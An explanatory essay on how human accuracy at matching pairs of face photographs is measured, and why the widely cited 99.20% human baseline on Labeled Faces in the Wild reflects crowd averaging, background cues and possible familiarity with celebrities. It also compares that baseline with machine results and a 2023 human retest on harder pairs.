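# How well people match pairs of faces, and how much it matters that the faces are famous

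## The face verification task and how human accuracy is scored

Face verification, which psychologists call face matching, is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Much everyday security depends on it, because people who check passports, driving licences and staff cards have to compare a face with a picture. Engineers test face recognition programs on the same task, and to judge how good a program is they have often looked for a human baseline, which is people's measured accuracy on the same test.

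People are worse at matching faces than the routine use of photo ID would suggest. *Identity in the spotlight* (Searston and Carragher, 2026) reports that average accuracy with strangers' faces often falls between 60% and 90%, depending on the test, even when the pictures are sharp, well lit and front-facing. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) gives error rates of 10% to 20% under ideal conditions, a range that includes people who check faces for a living. The task is usually easy when the viewer already knows the person. This makes it harder to set a human baseline, because the best-known measurements used photographs of public figures, whom viewers may already know.

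### Match pairs, mismatch pairs and identification

At an airport gate, a camera might photograph each traveller so that an officer can compare the new picture with the one in the passport. The two photographs are a match pair if they show the same person, and a mismatch pair if they show different people, as when someone travels on a cousin's passport. Engineers also call match pairs mated or genuine, and mismatch pairs non-mated or impostor. The officer can make two kinds of error, turning away the rightful holder or letting the cousin through, and most of the scoring described below depends on keeping them separate.

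In identification, by contrast, the officer has one photograph, the probe, and must find that person in a set of many, the gallery. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey of results on a much-used collection of news photographs. If a system judges 99% of pairs correctly and searches a gallery of 901 people, it will accept the right person and about 1% of the other 900, which makes ten candidates. If it then picks the right face out of those ten half the time, which would already be impressive, its identification rate is 50%. With 9,901 people in the gallery, it would have to choose from about 100 candidates. Even a very high verification score is therefore a poor predictor of how well the same person or program would search a watch-list.

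Older papers sometimes use these terms differently. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the report by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues that introduced the collection, called the pair task "pair matching" and reserved "face verification" for picking a person out of a fixed set, which most later writers would call identification.

### From answers to rates

In the simplest test, the viewer answers yes or no to whether two faces belong to the same person, and the answers are scored with two rates. The true accept rate is the share of match pairs that the viewer judged to be the same person. The false accept rate is the share of mismatch pairs that the viewer judged to be the same person. Psychologists call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

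Many tests ask for a confidence rating instead. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) gave 801 untrained volunteers a seven-point scale from absolute certainty that the people were different to absolute certainty that they were the same. The scorer converts ratings into yes or no answers by setting a threshold and counting anything above it as "same" and anything below it as "different". A seven-point scale allows six thresholds, each with its own true and false accept rates. With the threshold just above the midpoint, so that "I am not sure" counts as "different", the volunteers accepted 67% of match pairs and between 8.5% and 21% of mismatch pairs. The 21% figure is for the mismatch pairs that commercial face recognition programs had rated most alike. The researchers had deliberately made the mismatch pairs hard by picking strangers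 whom the programs would confuse.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true accept rate against the false accept rate, with one point per threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, because the viewer accepts more match pairs and more mismatch pairs. Someone who guesses stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The area under the curve summarizes the plot in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn match pair gets a higher rating than a randomly drawn mismatch pair, with ties counting half.

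Researchers can also average several viewers' ratings of a pair and score only the average. This measures crowd accuracy, rather than the individual accuracy of people answering alone.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Where there is only one threshold, researchers usually use signal detection theory. It assumes that each pair gives the viewer an impression of likeness, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for match pairs than for mismatch pairs. The viewer answers "same" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

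d' = z(true accept rate) − z(false accept rate)

c = −(z(true accept rate) + z(false accept rate)) / 2

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, shares above one half give positive numbers and shares below it give negative ones. A d' of 0 is chance. A negative c means a leaning towards "same person" and a positive c a leaning towards "different person", as *Masked and elusive* spells out. (In medical statistics "sensitivity" means the true accept rate itself, and some papers on matching follow that usage.)

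Suppose a viewer sees 100 match pairs and 100 mismatch pairs, and judges 90 of the match pairs and 12 of the mismatch pairs to show the same person. She is right on 178 of the 200 pairs, or 89%. Since z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.12) is −1.175, her d' is about 2.46 and her c is about −0.05, which is almost no bias. If the two bell curves describe her well, the area under her ROC curve is about 0.96.

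The formula doesn't give a finite d' for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features*, replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of pairs of that kind. The highest possible d' then depends on N, which matters when comparing top scores across tests. A flawless viewer gets a d' of 3.92 with 20 pairs of each kind and 5.15 with 100. Edakoth and colleagues, whose volunteers saw only three match pairs each, pooled everyone's answers instead of computing a d' for each person.

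The two rates are worth reporting alongside any summary figure. *Understanding face matching* finds no consistent link across viewers between skill at accepting match pairs and skill at rejecting mismatch pairs, and sometimes a weak negative one. Time pressure and lack of sleep also tend to reduce accuracy especially on mismatch pairs.

### Why percent correct can mislead

Percent correct depends on the mix of pairs in the test. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, describe an extreme case in which 90% of the pairs match, so a person with no skill who says "same" every time scores 90%. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In the table below, the invented viewer's d' stays at roughly 2.46, and only her threshold and the mix of pairs change.

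| Threshold for "same" | True accept rate | False accept rate | c | % correct, half match pairs | % correct, 90% match pairs | % correct, 10% match pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.34 | −0.82 | 82 | 95 | 69 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Strict | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 82 | 69 | 95 |
| Very strict | 0.26 | 0.001 | 1.87 | 63 | 33 | 93 |

Her ability to tell faces apart is the same in every cell, but her score ranges from 33% to 95%. The lenient threshold gives her the highest score when most pairs are matches and the lowest when most are mismatches.

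Most laboratory tests use equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs, which removes the arithmetical problem, but very few real travellers carry someone else's passport. Viewers also answer differently when mismatch pairs are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, described in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, viewers missed 25% of mismatch pairs when these made up half the trials and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. A balanced test may therefore understate how often the same people would make false accepts at a real checkpoint. Edakoth and colleagues used more mismatch pairs than match pairs, showing each volunteer nine and three respectively, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed people towards answering "different".

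Engineers often test machines by fixing the false accept rate at a very low level, such as 1 in 1,000, and reporting the true accept rate at that level. This measure is far harsher than percent correct. Under the bell-curve assumption, a viewer who gets 89% on a balanced test would accept only about 26% of match pairs if she had to hold her false accepts to 1 in 1,000 (bottom row of the table). Machines once also did poorly on this measure. The best earlier method listed in *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014) accepted 41.66% of match pairs at that level (a cautious figure, one standard deviation below the average of ten trials). According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, current systems miss fewer than 1% of match pairs at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times stricter.

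Measuring such low rates takes many mismatch pairs. The standard test on Labeled Faces in the Wild has 3,000, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 is three pairs and a rate of 1 in 10,000 is less than one. To test machines at these rates, researchers compared nearly every photograph in the collection with every other, which yields about 47 million mismatch scores per trial. Volunteers can't judge that many pairs, so studies mostly report human accuracy as percent correct or d'. Comparing these figures with a machine's true accept rate at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the bell curves hold far out in their tails, where there are hardly any human answers to check them against.

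### Familiar faces

A high d' shows that a viewer could tell match pairs from mismatch pairs, but not how they did it. One way is to already know the people. A face is familiar if the viewer knew the person before the test, either in person or from the media, so the same photograph can be familiar to one viewer and unfamiliar to another.

In *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked people to sort 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities, into one pile per person, without telling them how many people to expect. British students who did not know either woman made a median of 7.5 piles, and none of the 20 students got the right answer. Dutch viewers who knew both women made a median of two piles, and almost all of them sorted the photographs perfectly. Sorting relies on the same judgement as verification, repeated many times, though the tasks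 are not quite the same.

Ali and Chien (2025), in *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*, ran the test in both directions. Taiwanese and Pakistani viewers each made an average of 2.8 piles for two celebrities from their own country. For the other country's pair, the Taiwanese made 8.3 and the Pakistanis 6.4. This makes it unlikely that the Dutch viewers were simply better at sorting faces of any kind. Everyone in the Taiwanese and Pakistani groups sorted the strangers first, so practice may have helped a little with the familiar set, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

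Fame is only a rough guide to familiarity, even in the celebrity's own country. All 24 Taiwanese viewers in that study knew the singer Jay Chou, but only 18 knew the actor Bolin Chen, and the researchers had already dropped two volunteers who knew neither man. The students whom Jenkins and colleagues asked about 40 British celebrities knew 91% of them on average. A label such as "celebrity" therefore describes whom a typical viewer is likely to know, and researchers have to ask each viewer to find out whom that viewer does know. After their test, Searston and Carragher showed each participant a new photograph of every person and re-sorted the pairs by that participant's answers. They counted a mismatch pair, which contains two people, as recognised if the participant knew either one.

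Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark for face verification programs, doesn't allow anyone in the training pictures to appear in the test pairs, so a program cannot learn a test face in advance. Human viewers, however, may already know some of the faces from the news, and the dataset's maintainers concede that people "had an unfair advantage" on it. When people score highly on pairs of public figures, it is therefore unclear whether the score reflects skill with faces in general or familiarity with the people shown.

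## Labeled Faces in the Wild, 2009: where the 99.20% figure comes from

Engineers have widely used 99.20% as a human baseline for Labeled Faces in the Wild. The figure comes from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, a 2009 paper by Kumar, Berg and colleagues. Most of the paper is about new methods for comparing faces by machine, and the test of people takes up about a page. The researchers ran it because nobody had yet published a human score on the collection. Their figure is the score of a crowd, and the photographs contained many clues besides the faces.

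### The photographs and the test pairs

The pictures are news photographs that Tamara Berg and others at Berkeley had gathered from web articles. A program had used the captions to label the faces, but only 77% of its labels were right. Learned-Miller and colleagues removed the duplicates and named the faces by hand. They dropped any face they could not name from the caption or general knowledge, which left 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people.

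Some of the people in the collection, such as George W. Bush, Hu Jintao and Madonna, were very famous. But according to counts that Learned-Miller and colleagues published in 2008, 4,069 of the 5,749 people (71%) have only one photograph, and only five have more than 80. Many of the others in the collection were presumably in the news only briefly, and a typical viewer would not know them.

The photographs also show much more than faces. The software that located each face drew a box around part of the head, and the researchers enlarged this box to 2.2 times its width and height before cropping the picture, so the original box fills only about a fifth of the finished image. The rest is hair, neck, clothing and background, such as a tennis court or a row of flags.

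The standard test has 6,000 pairs, half of which show the same person. To make a match pair, a computer picked someone at random from the 1,680 people with at least two photographs, then picked two of that person's photographs. To make a mismatch pair, it picked two people at random and took one photograph of each. It did not try to find people who looked alike, so a mismatch pair might show a young woman and an old man. Such pairs are much easier than the look-alike pairs that Edakoth and colleagues chose.

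The draw also made match pairs more likely than mismatch pairs to show well-known people. Everyone in a match pair had at least two photographs in the collection, whereas in about half of the mismatch pairs, one would expect both people to have only one. Because the computer rejected repeated pairs, someone with two photographs could supply only one match pair, so to find 3,000 match pairs among 1,680 people, it had to draw more heavily on those with more photographs. The number of photographs is only a rough sign of fame, but it suggests that familiarity, if it helped, would have helped mostly with the match pairs.

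### Ten answers for every pair

Kumar and colleagues put the pairs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Ten workers rated each pair by how confident they were that it showed the same person or different people. The researchers averaged the ten ratings for each pair and drew an ROC curve from the averages. They took this procedure from a 2007 study by O'Toole, Phillips and others. Unlike the programs, the workers saw no training examples.

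The researchers did this for three versions of the pictures. In the first, workers saw the photographs as they appear in the collection. In the second, the researchers blacked out everything except the face and, sometimes, parts of the hair, ears and neck. In the third, they reversed the mask, hiding the face and leaving everything around it.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy of the averaged ratings | Pairs wrong, out of 6,000 |
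|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| Face only | 97.53% | about 148 |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% | about 344 |

Hiding the surroundings tripled the number of errors. The third result is stranger, because the crowd did well without seeing any faces at all. The best program in the same paper, which used only the face, got 85.29%. (The dataset's maintainers later lowered this to 84.52%, because the program had failed to process 53 pairs and the researchers had given it credit for most of them. The correction does not affect the human scores.)

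Kumar and colleagues report a total of 240,000 answers, but ten answers for each of 6,000 pairs makes 60,000 per test, or 180,000 for the three tests they describe. They may have run a fourth test that they did not describe, which would account for the difference, or the total may be a mistake. Either way, each of the three percentages is based on ten answers per pair.

More importantly, Kumar and colleagues do not report how many workers took part, where they lived, or whether the same person could do more than one version of the test. A worker who had already seen a whole photograph might have remembered it when the version without the face came up. The researchers also do not state which threshold on the ROC curve gave each percentage. The benchmark's rules require engineers to choose a program's threshold without looking at the test answers. If Kumar and colleagues picked the best point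 on each human curve afterwards, the human scores are slightly too high.

### What averaging does to a score

Imagine viewers who are each right 80% of the time, on every pair, and whose mistakes are independent. Ten of them look at a pair and vote, and a coin decides if they split five to five. The chance that at least six are right is 96.7%. The chance of a tie is 2.6%, and the coin gives the right answer in half of those cases. The crowd is therefore right about 98% of the time:

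0.967 + 0.026 / 2 ≈ 0.980

Each viewer judges 80% of the pairs correctly, while the crowd judges 98% correctly. If each viewer were right 84% of the time, the crowd would reach 99.2%.

Viewers' mistakes are correlated because they all look at the same two photographs. If a man has grown a beard and lost weight between two pictures, most people who don't know him may take him for someone else. If so, asking more people makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Averaging removes mistakes peculiar to one viewer, such as a lapse of attention or a misplaced click, but keeps those that most viewers share.

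White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, measured how much more accurate crowds are than individuals. They used the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which has 168 pairs of photographs of strangers' faces. Half the pairs show the same person twice, photographed on the same day with different cameras, and the other half show two people who look similar. Three hundred people had taken the test alone and averaged 89.9%, with scores from 62% to 100%. The researchers then drew random groups from these 300 and used the majority answer as each group's response.

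Groups of 32 averaged 99.2%, and groups of 64 averaged 99.5%. Only two of the 300 individuals beat the larger groups. Grouping also helped the 47 people who had scored below 83%. The best of them got 82.1% individually, while groups of eight or more averaged 85.4%.

These gains are large, but they would have been larger if viewers' mistakes had been independent. With independent mistakes and every viewer right on 89.9% of pairs, a group of eight would have reached 99.7%, and a group of 32 would have been wrong less than once in ten million pairs. The real groups of 32 were wrong about once in 125 pairs, so nearly all of their errors must have been on pairs that misled many people at once.

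White and colleagues also ran versions with averaged ratings, which are closer to what Kumar and colleagues did. In one, 60 Mechanical Turk workers rated the 40 hardest pairs of the Glasgow test from 1 to 7. Half of the workers rated how similar the two pictures were, and the other half rated how likely the pictures were to show the same person. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for different numbers of raters.

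| Raters averaged | "How similar are the pictures?" | "How likely is it the same person?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.843 | 0.941 |
| 8 | 0.892 | 0.971 |
| 29 | 0.917 | 0.985 |

The right-hand column is closer to the 2009 test, where workers also judged identity. Most of the gain came from the first eight raters. In an earlier version with similarity ratings, the benefit levelled off at around ten raters, well short of a perfect score. White and colleagues attribute this to mismatch pairs that most viewers find more alike than some match pairs. But 29 people rating similarity also did worse than four people rating identity, so some of the shared error seems to come from what researchers ask people to judge, and not only from the photographs.

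Other studies also find that pooling answers helps with strangers' faces. Kramer and Javorková (2025), in *Face matching as a majority*, compared ways of combining answers on three tests and found that following the majority worked best on all three. Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues note in *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* that averaging even two people's answers is better than relying on one person's.

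The 99.20% is therefore the accuracy of crowds of ten, and a typical worker probably did worse. The published figures are not enough to work out how much worse. Workers who were each right 84% of the time could have produced that score if their mistakes were independent and the researchers counted votes, but each worker would have needed about 99% if nearly all the mistakes were shared. The Glasgow result shows that the gap can be wide, since groups that scored 99.2% were made up of people whose individual accuracy was 89.9%. But the Glasgow test used look-alike strangers and photos with almost no background, so its individual score cannot be assumed to apply to these workers.

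Averaging also hides careless work. In one of their online studies, White and colleagues excluded 25 of 87 volunteers who had failed to give the top similarity rating to pairs of identical photographs. Kumar and colleagues describe no such check for their face test. One or two careless workers in ten would hardly have changed the average for most pairs, but they would have lowered any measure of individual accuracy.

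Confidence ratings can also increase the effect of familiarity, because averaging them gives more weight to people who are sure. Suppose ten workers rate a match pair on a scale from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same). Three of them know the man and answer +3. The other seven have never seen him and lean slightly the wrong way, at −1. A vote would go seven to three for "different", but the average rating is +0.2, which is on the correct side of zero. A few workers who recognise a public figure can therefore make the group's answer correct even when most of the group is wrong. Nobody knows how often this happened in 2009, but the method allowed it.

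### How the crowd managed without the faces

Kumar and colleagues attribute the 94.27% to what surrounds the face. Some photographs of the same person share a background, sports pictures and press conferences look recognisable, and hair also helps. On this account, a worker compares the two surroundings and answers "same" if they fit together, without needing to know who anyone is.

This must be part of the answer, especially for mismatch pairs. When a computer has picked two people at random, a worker can often tell from the hair, build or clothes that they are different people. One may be wearing a football shirt and the other an evening dress.

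The match pairs are harder to explain. The crowd made about 344 errors in total. Even if all of them had been on the 3,000 match pairs, the crowd would still have accepted about 2,656 of those pairs, or 89%. Something outside the face must have linked the two pictures in at least that many cases.

Shared settings could account for many of these. Learned-Miller and colleagues removed copies of the same photograph but kept pictures that different photographers had taken of a celebrity at almost the same moment, from slightly different angles. Someone who was in the news for only one event may have had all their pictures taken there, perhaps in the same clothes. More than four fifths of the people who could appear in match pairs have two to five photographs, so such pairs may be common.

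But Learned-Miller and colleagues also say that pictures of the same person in the collection tend to come from different places. Their example is an athlete photographed once during a sporting event and once at a news conference. The backgrounds and clothes in such a pair would suggest two different people. A worker might still match the hair or the build, but these are weaker clues, and a haircut can change between two photographs.

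A worker who already knew the athlete would have another way to get the answer. She might recognise him on court by his long hair and headband, then recognise the same hair behind the microphones at the news conference. She might also recognise a head of state at a familiar lectern, or an actress in a dress that had been in all the papers. The surroundings would help her identify each person, so the two settings would not need to have anything in common.

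If workers were matching settings, they should have done about equally well with famous and obscure people, and much worse when the two photographs came from different events. If they were recognising people, their accuracy should have depended on whom they knew and dropped less across different events. Kumar and colleagues did not ask the workers whether they knew anyone in the pictures, and did not sort the pairs by fame or setting. They published one curve and one percentage for the pictures without faces, which fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

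The difference affects the advice that Kumar and colleagues drew from the result. They recommended that programs use only the face, because the surroundings could raise scores on this collection but not accuracy in real use. If people were matching backgrounds, the 94.27% is good evidence for this advice, since a program could learn to do the same. If people were recognising celebrities from their hair and clothes, it is weaker evidence, because a program that had never seen those celebrities could not do that. The advice is still sensible, because some pairs do share a background.

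The same uncertainty applies to the drop from 99.20% to 97.53%. Cropping out the surroundings removed shared backgrounds, but also clues to who a well-known person was. The 97.53% figure is the fairer one to compare with a program that sees only the face. But it still comes from a crowd rather than one person, and a worker who knew Madonna's face would have recognized it in a tight crop too.

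## Machines measured against the 2009 figure, and a 2023 retest on harder pairs

In 2009, the best program that Kumar and colleagues tested trailed their crowd by about 12 percentage points on pictures of the face alone. By 2014 engineers had almost closed the gap, and two papers mentioned the comparison with people in their titles. Both research groups compared their program's score with the crowd's 2009 score of 97.53% and tested no people themselves. Kumar and colleagues had calculated that score by averaging ten workers' ratings of each cropped pair.

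### DeepFace and GaussianFace

*DeepFace*, a paper from Facebook by Taigman, Yang and colleagues, reported an accuracy of 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Their program finds 67 points on a face, fits a generic three-dimensional head to them, and uses it to turn the face to the front. A neural network then converts the turned face into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the program classifies two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. The researchers had trained the network to tell apart 4,030 Facebook users in 4.4 million photographs. Accuracy fell to 94.3% when they aligned the faces only in two dimensions, and to 87.9% when they did not align them at all.

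The results table lists "Human, cropped" at 97.53% and the program at 97.35%. The program got about 159 of 6,000 pairs wrong, and the crowd about 148. The gap of 0.18 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the program's score (0.25 points), so it is too small to show which was more accurate. Like the crowd's score, the program's was a combined result. It came from several networks, and one network alone scored 97.00%.

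Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, reported 98.52% accuracy. The dataset's results page listed their score in June 2014, four weeks after DeepFace's. GaussianFace is a statistical method designed to learn from several collections of photographs, even when they look different from the test pictures. Lu and Tang drew 40,000 training pairs from each of four other collections. The part of the program that describes faces scored 89.33% when trained only on Labeled Faces in the Wild and 97.79% when trained on the other four as well. Adding a second part, which makes the final decision, raised accuracy to 98.52%.

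The cropped-face figure was the fairer comparison for programs that ignored the surroundings, though neither paper argues for using it instead of 99.20%. It was also easier to beat. GaussianFace made about 89 errors, well below the 148 made by the crowd that saw cropped faces, but nearly twice the 48 made by the crowd that saw whole photographs. Lu and Tang give both human figures and label the one they beat as "cropped", though their paper's title does not make that distinction.

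| Judge | Year | Accuracy | Pairs wrong, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 2014 | 97.35% | about 159 |
| Crowd, face only | 2009 | 97.53% | about 148 |
| GaussianFace | 2014 | 98.52% | about 89 |
| Crowd, whole photograph | 2009 | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+ | 2014 | 99.47% | about 32 |
| FaceNet | 2015 | 99.63% | about 22 |
| Baidu's program | 2015 | 99.77% | 14 |

DeepID2+, one of a series of neural networks covered in the survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues, passed the higher human figure before the end of 2014, so the choice between the human figures no longer mattered.

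Programs may have overtaken the typical worker much earlier than they overtook either crowd. Nobody published the workers' individual accuracy, but if it was around 90%, a program first matched it in 2011, when a method that Learned-Miller and colleagues describe reached 90.57%. Programs caught up with ten people working together in the 2014 papers.

### Wrong labels near 100%

Some of the dataset's labels are wrong. Its home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, lists seven pairs in the standard test that are labelled as matches but show two different people (the text above the list still gives the number as six). One photograph labelled Janica Kostelic shows Anja Paerson. The name Jim O'Brien covers two different men, which makes two pairs wrong. The maintainers have left the errors in place, and ask researchers to do the same, so that new scores remain comparable with old ones.

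A judge who made no mistakes would therefore get seven pairs "wrong" and score 99.88%. At 85% accuracy nobody would notice, but by 2015 the wrong labels made up a large share of the remaining errors. *FaceNet* (2015), a paper from Google, reports 99.63%, or about 22 errors. Thirteen of these were match pairs that the program had rejected, and in five of the thirteen the program was right and the label was wrong. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *Targeting Ultimate Accuracy*, a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, reported 14 errors, again including five wrong labels. (The maintainers found the other two later, in 2017 and 2018.)

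The five bad pairs affect how big an improvement looks. On the official scores, Baidu's program made about 38% fewer errors than Google's. Without those pairs, Google's program made about 17 errors and Baidu's about 9, a reduction of nearly half. Either way the difference is eight pairs, which is very little evidence for ranking two programs. Liu and colleagues themselves concluded that the field needed a new benchmark.

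The wrong labels matter less for the 2014 claims. Even if all seven had counted against the crowd that judged cropped faces and none against GaussianFace, GaussianFace would still have been ahead by about 52 pairs. DeepFace was only 11 pairs behind the crowd, so seven labels are not negligible in that comparison.

Labelling errors can also penalise workers for recognising the faces. A worker who followed skiing might have recognised both women in the Kostelic pair and correctly answered "different", only to be marked wrong because the official label was "same". Someone who knew neither woman might have guessed "same" and been marked correct.

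### Had the workers seen these people before?

Two groups of experts looked at the human scores and worried about familiarity in opposite directions.

Learned-Miller and colleagues, who maintain the dataset, thought the scores overstated how well people match faces. The workers had an "unfair advantage" because they had already seen pictures of many of the celebrities in the test, which every version of the benchmark prohibits for machines.

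Engineers mostly enforce the rule by comparing names. Taigman and colleagues checked the names of their Facebook users against the dataset, and Liu and colleagues removed people by name from their collection of 1.2 million celebrity photographs. Name checks can miss people, since the dataset lists the same woman as both Talisa Bratt and Talisa Soto. But a few such misses would teach a machine far less about the dataset's faces than a newspaper reader already knows about the faces of presidents and film stars.

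Lu and Tang thought comparisons with machines might underrate human skill, because the viewers had to match "cropped faces of people previously unfamiliar to them". They argued that people cope well with changes in lighting and pose when they know a face, but much less well when they don't. Partly for this reason, they wrote that surpassing the human score might "only be symbolically significant".

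It isn't clear which experiments they meant. The remark comes directly after the figures of 99.20% and 97.53%, and the word "cropped" fits the 2009 test. But the same discussion begins with a list of earlier laboratory comparisons between people and programs, which "those experiments" could also mean. In one of these, *Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks* (2012), Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues found that machines were never less accurate than people on difficult frontal photographs. Such comparisons usually use pictures of volunteers, whom viewers are unlikely to know, so the remark would be reasonable there.

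If it refers to the 2009 test, it is an assumption, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where Lu and Tang describe the dataset as photographs of "public figures". They also suggest that a program's training resembles the way people become familiar with individuals. The resemblance is limited, because the benchmark's rules allow a program to learn how faces in general change with age or lighting, but not to learn about the particular people in the test.

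The two groups agree that knowing a face makes it easier to match, but disagree about whether the workers knew the faces. Kumar and colleagues did not ask the workers, so there are no data on this, and the dataset's mixture of famous and obscure people doesn't settle it either.

The answer could make a large difference. Suppose the crowd was always right on pairs where some of the workers knew the people. If such pairs made up half the test, then an overall score of 97.53% would mean 95.1% on the rest:

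(0.9753 − 0.50) / 0.50 ≈ 0.951

If participants knew the faces in three quarters of the pairs and matched all of those correctly, an overall score of 97.53% would mean they scored 90.1% on the rest. If they knew none of the faces, their score on strangers' faces would be 97.53%. Both cases fit the published result. In the first, programs might have passed people on strangers' faces well before 2014, but checking this would require the programs' scores on the same pairs.

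### Sixty people and forty difficult pairs

*Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) tested people on pairs from newer, harder variants of the dataset. By then the best programs made almost no errors on the original, and the two researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, wanted to know whether people could correctly judge the pairs that machines still got wrong.

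The 2023 retest used four variants of Labeled Faces in the Wild. One pairs photographs taken at different ages, another pairs different poses, a third mixes sharp and poor-quality images, and the fourth adds face masks. Each variant has 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 mismatched pairs, and the images are only 112 by 112 pixels.

Knoche and Rigoll ran three face recognition programs on all the pairs and calculated a certainty from 0 to 100% for each program's answer. They averaged the three certainties for each pair and divided the scale into five equal bands. From each band of each of the four variants, they randomly picked one match pair and one mismatch pair, for a total of 40 pairs.

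Sixty volunteers, aged 20 to 72, judged these 40 pairs online in the spring of 2023. For each pair they chose "same" or "different" and moved a slider to show how sure they were. Their mean individual accuracy was 67.25%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better on mismatch pairs than on match pairs, perhaps because a mask or twenty years of ageing can make someone look like a different person. More confident volunteers tended to be more accurate, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. As a group, the three programs were more accurate than the volunteers.

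People were more accurate than the programs only in a further set of surveys with the same volunteers, on pairs where the programs' average certainty was below 10%. Knoche and Rigoll assembled 7,445 pairs for these surveys, choosing most of them because at least one program had been less than 50% certain, and showed each pair to a single volunteer.

The result is real, but sorting the pairs by the programs' certainty helped produce it. A program that is less than 10% certain is close to guessing, so anyone with some skill has a good chance of beating it on those pairs. If the researchers had sorted the pairs by people's certainty instead, the programs would probably have easily beaten people on the pairs people were least sure about. The finding shows that people and programs find different pairs difficult, which one needs to know before combining them.

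Knoche and Rigoll combined people's and programs' judgments by letting a confident person overrule an uncertain program. The gain was largest for the weakest program on masked faces, where 1,871 human decisions raised the score from 73.53% to 75.88%. For the best program on photographs taken at different ages, 17 human decisions raised the score from 96.03% to 96.13%, or six more pairs right out of 6,000. The score did not change in one of the twelve combinations. The researchers set the rule's cut-offs by trial, apparently on the same pairs they scored, so the gains on new photographs might be smaller.

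The study does not show how much familiarity with the faces helped. Knoche and Rigoll recorded each volunteer's age, gender and ethnicity, but not which faces the volunteer knew, and they list the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces as a limitation. The people in the original dataset were in the news by 2007 at the latest, when the youngest volunteers were about four years old, so older volunteers might be expected to know more of the faces and to score higher if familiarity helped much. The researchers found no significant differences by age, but this is only weak evidence that familiarity made little difference. Sixty people are too few to reveal a modest effect, older viewers may differ in other ways, and a 20-year-old can know a film star who became famous before they could read.

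### Why 99% became 67%

Knoche and Rigoll cite the 99.2% of 2009 as the earlier measurement of human accuracy. That figure and the 2023 one measure very different things, so the lower 2023 figure doesn't show that people became much worse at matching faces.

Part of the difference comes from scoring, because the 2009 figure is based on averaged ratings and the 2023 figure on individual answers. Suppose ten viewers, each with a 67.25% chance of being right on every pair, decided by majority vote and broke ties at random. If their mistakes were independent, the group would be right about 86% of the time, which would recover 19 of the 32 percentage points between 67.25% and 99.20%. But viewers share many of their mistakes, as White and colleagues found with strangers' faces, so averaging would probably recover less.

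The remaining 13 points or more must come from differences in the pictures people saw. The 2009 crowd that scored 99.20% saw whole news photographs, including clothes and backgrounds. People who saw only cropped faces scored 97.53%, which still leaves about 11 points to explain. The difficulty of the pairs is the obvious candidate. In the original test, a computer drew the mismatched pairs at random. *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* quotes a complaint that almost all of these pairs "are quite easy to distinguish". The complaint comes from the team behind another variant of the test, which they built from 3,000 pairs of people who look alike.

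The 2023 pairs were hard because they came from difficult variants and because the researchers spread them evenly over the bands of certainty. In all four variants, the programs were at least 95% certain about most pairs, so a random sample would have consisted mainly of pairs that were easy for the programs. Instead, four fifths of the 40 pairs came from bands below 80%. This made the test harder for people too, because in the larger surveys their accuracy rose and fell with the programs' certainty. A random sample from the same variants would very likely have given a score above 67.25%.

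Familiarity may also have contributed, if the 2009 workers knew more of the faces than the 2023 volunteers did. The two studies can't show how much, because they differed in too many other ways.

### What machines can do now

A program that scored well on news photographs could do worse on other kinds of pictures. Liu and colleagues set their program to accept only one mismatch pair in 10,000, and on Labeled Faces in the Wild it accepted 97.38% of match pairs. They then took a program trained on celebrities and tested it on mobile phone pictures of about 3,300 Chinese people. At the same setting, it accepted only 85% of match pairs. Adding photographs of Chinese celebrities to the training raised this to 92.5%, even though the training photographs included none of the people in the test.

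Commercial programs are now far better than this on good photographs. Edakoth and colleagues (2026) report that, on images like those governments use, modern systems can miss fewer than 1% of match pairs while accepting fewer than one mismatch pair in a million. The four commercial programs in their own study missed no more than about 1% of match pairs when set to accept one mismatch pair in a million. The photographs were passport-style pictures of about 2,000 people who had agreed to take part in research, so fame played no role. Poor images still reduce accuracy, and error rates vary between demographic groups.

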